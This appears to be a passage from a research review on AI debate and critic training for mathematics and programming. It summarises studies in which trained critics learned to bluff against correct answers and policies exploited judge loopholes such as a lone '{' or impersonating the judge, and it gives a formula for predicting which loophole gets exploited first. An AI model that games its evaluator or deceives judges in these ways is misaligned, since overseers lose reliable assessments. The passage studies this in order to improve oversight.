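Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time but stressed the opposite result. They also trained one policy as both answerer and critic on competition mathematics, with a much smaller model as judge. Accuracy rose, and with the small judge it ended between the levels reached by training without a critic and by training on true answers. But the critic learned to attack solutions in harsh, emotive language regardless of their quality, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a version where the critic had the final turn, the critic first agreed with the solution and then used that turn to denounce it.

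Accuracy could rise while the judge got worse because the answerer only needs correct answers to earn more reward than wrong ones. If the judge rejects 90% of correct answers and 97% of wrong ones, correct answers earn 0.10 on average and wrong ones 0.03, so training still favours correct answers.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between the two studies mainly to difficulty. They say the other team's starting policy already solved most of the problems and the judging task was also nearly solved, which probably led the team to handicap the policy by restricting its reasoning to 768 tokens. This explanation makes sense because easy problems leave a critic little to gain except by making things up. When 95% of answers are correct, a critic that gets every wrong answer rejected earns an average reward of only 0.05. If it also persuades the judge to reject a fifth of the correct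 answers, it earns 0.24. When 70% are correct, doing the same raises its reward from 0.30 to 0.44.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's own critic came to dominate in the pilot runs without word limits, and the calculation shows that the trick still works when 30% of answers are wrong. A limit of 768 tokens also leaves room for several hundred words, far more than DeepMind allowed its critic. The strength of the judge probably matters too. DeepMind's critic started bluffing when the researchers weakened the judge, and when Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the wrongful rejections increased more slowly but did not stop. Repeating their experiment with 100-word critiques would be a fairly cheap way to separate these explanations.

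The two studies' results are more consistent for the answers than for the judge. In both, a policy trained with a critic against a weaker judge became more accurate than one trained without a critic. Wells and colleagues present their result cautiously because it comes from a single random seed and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

### When a critic helps without training

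Training runs are expensive, so other researchers have looked for conditions they can check before training. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual puzzles. Unlike a critic rewarded with $1-r$, their critic could agree with the answer. They compared the critic's effect with a baseline in which the answerer argued for its own answer unopposed.

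The critic helped in three of five model pairings, where judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. In these pairings, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. For one of them, reviewers of the transcripts found that the judge had worked out 67–82% of its correct verdicts for itself without a critic, but only 16–31% with one. This looks like the over-reliance seen in human raters.

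The two conditions always held or failed together, so five pairings can't show which matters more. The pairings that benefited were also the most capable ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), by the same researchers, adds a set of mathematics problems and states the condition as a minimum ability the judge must have.

They also found that further replies added nothing to the benefit of one critique, whereas in DeepMind's experiment a reply helped the weakened judge. The results are compatible. Without training, nothing has pushed the critic to invent flaws, so the answerer has little to correct. A reply may become useful only when training has taught the critic to invent them.

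Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, used selection as a cheap substitute for training in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). They sampled 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, and had a weak judge score every combination. Optimising a player then means choosing its best-scoring texts more often. If the answerer draws $n$ answers at random from a pool of $N$ and keeps the one with the highest score, the answer ranked $k$-th from the bottom survives with probability

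$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With $N=50$ and $n=10$, the option the judge rates highest is chosen 18% of the time instead of 2%. The researchers can raise this pressure on the answerer and the critic separately, which is hard to do in real training.

On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them more persuasive but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. Letting the answerer reply to the critic helped further on programs and visual puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. On average, also selecting the critic for winning made no significant difference compared with only prompting a model to criticise.

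This conflicts with DeepMind's experience. In preliminary runs there, training with a frozen critic gave results similar to or worse than training with no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic has to train alongside the answerer. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two methods differ in the amount and kind of optimisation pressure they apply. Long training can teach the answerer a trick that works on every question, such as impersonating the judge, and a frozen critic can't adapt to it. Choosing among 50 existing answers to one question can't produce such a trick. Arcadia Alignment mentions that its method is limited in both the amount and kind of pressure. It also used only 28 questions for the main results, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from optimising the critic.

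### Predicting which loophole a policy will find

The acceptance model predicts that training moves a policy towards errors that its evaluator accepts. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested a more specific version of this claim by predicting before training which error a policy would exploit first. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems against AI judges that compared its answers with the correct ones. Judges of this kind sometimes accept nonsense, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The study tracked 14 such patterns.

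A policy can learn a pattern only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. The researchers therefore multiplied the two rates:

$$\text{exposure}=\hat p\times\text{FPR},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the pattern and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. Each training step used 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 4% of answers and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about six rewards per step. One that fools the judge 90% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns 0.7, so the policy should find it later or not at all.

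The untouched policy almost never produced the patterns: 19 times in 174,760 answers. The researchers therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on data in which each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. They rotated these shares across three starting policies, so that how often a pattern appeared didn't depend on how readily a judge accepted it. Further runs tested the prediction with one pattern blocked by a rule, and with only two patterns planted in small amounts:

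| Test | Runs with exploitation | First loophole named by exposure | Named by false-positive rate alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 patterns planted | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| One pattern blocked | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Two patterns planted | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The main test comprised 36 runs with seven judges, and no pattern took hold in 24 of them. How often the policy produced a pattern was also a poor guide by itself to which one would take hold, predicting it correctly in only 2 of the other 12 runs.

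The starting rate mattered less later in training. In six runs, a second pattern became established after the first, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. This fits the formula for the optimum of RLHF, where a high enough reward can outweigh a low starting probability. Early on, the policy exploits patterns it already produces fairly often. With more training, it can move to the patterns the judge accepts most readily, as long as it still produces them occasionally. In the file example, prefix bugs might spread first if they are common, and timing bugs might later replace them.

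Exploitation happened only on hard problems. The training algorithm compares each answer with seven others to the same problem, and if the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight, an accepted answer counts for

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

The judges that could be fooled at first accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a value near 1.9, and about 64% on easy problems, which gives 0.7. A trick that works therefore counts for much more on problems where honest attempts usually fail. To spread, it also has to work more often than the average answer. In the one blocked run where the prediction failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern on 30% of problems and the policy's answers overall about 26% of the time, so the pattern gained almost nothing and never spread.

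This is mildly encouraging for critics, because a critic can stop training from spreading a flaw without exposing every instance of it. It has to get answers with the flaw rejected more often than the policy's other answers to the same prompt, which is easiest where the policy often succeeds. The blocked runs are less encouraging about fixing flaws one at a time. When the researchers blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, a different one did so only 10 or 20 steps later, in runs of 300 steps.

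The experiment used one small policy, no critic, and patterns that a person would spot at once. The researchers planted those patterns, so the experiment shows which of several available errors training will amplify, but not how often a policy comes up with a subtle error on its own. Researchers could apply the same method to assisted raters by measuring how often a policy makes each kind of bug and how often raters with a critic accept it, then checking which bugs become more common during training.

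### From AI judges to human raters

The same trick fools a frozen judge every time, but human raters would soon notice solutions that announce the judge's approval, and they would tell each other and the developers. Crude exploits like those that took over DeepMind's baseline would probably disappear quickly, leaving only subtle ones.

A critic with a reward of $1-r$ objects to nearly everything, so raters can't infer anything from the fact that it objected. Raters who keep finding its objections false may start to dismiss true ones too. If a word limit restricts the critic to one point and the rater finds that point false, the rater may conclude that the answer is sound and stop looking for flaws. Tired raters are more likely to make either mistake.

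One clear advantage of human raters is that they can settle a dispute by running the program or looking up the theorem. But when participants researched GPT-4's answers themselves, they often became more confident in the wrong ones.

Direct comparisons of human and AI judges have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between two statements about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and choose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single AI adviser arguing for one of the statements, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below chance, partly because the study deliberately included people with mistaken beliefs, so choosing again at random would have raised their accuracy to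 50%. The gain is therefore less impressive than it looks, though still better than DeepMind's fact-checkers managed with two opposed arguments.

Among AI judges of the same debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite significant. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which concerned COVID-19, AI judges that imitated particular kinds of people reached 78.5% with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. So an AI judge may be more accurate than people and still respond differently to an argument. The study by Carro and colleagues used debaters that had not been trained to win, and each participant judged only once, so it can't show how people cope with a critic that has learned to bluff, or how their judging changes over weeks of work.

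In ordinary RLHF, what raters learn affects the policy only when developers next update the reward model. Until then, the policy is in much the same situation as DeepMind's answerer. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect people to become even less involved in individual verdicts, because an AI agent's single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens. They envision AI models doing the judging while people write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

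Researchers could run a test with human raters and avoid most of the cost by not using them during training. They could save answers and critiques from the beginning, middle and end of a run like DeepMind's, then have people rate the answers with and without the critiques. If raters who see the critiques accept more wrong answers from the end of the run than from the beginning, then what the policy and critic learned against an AI judge also works on people.
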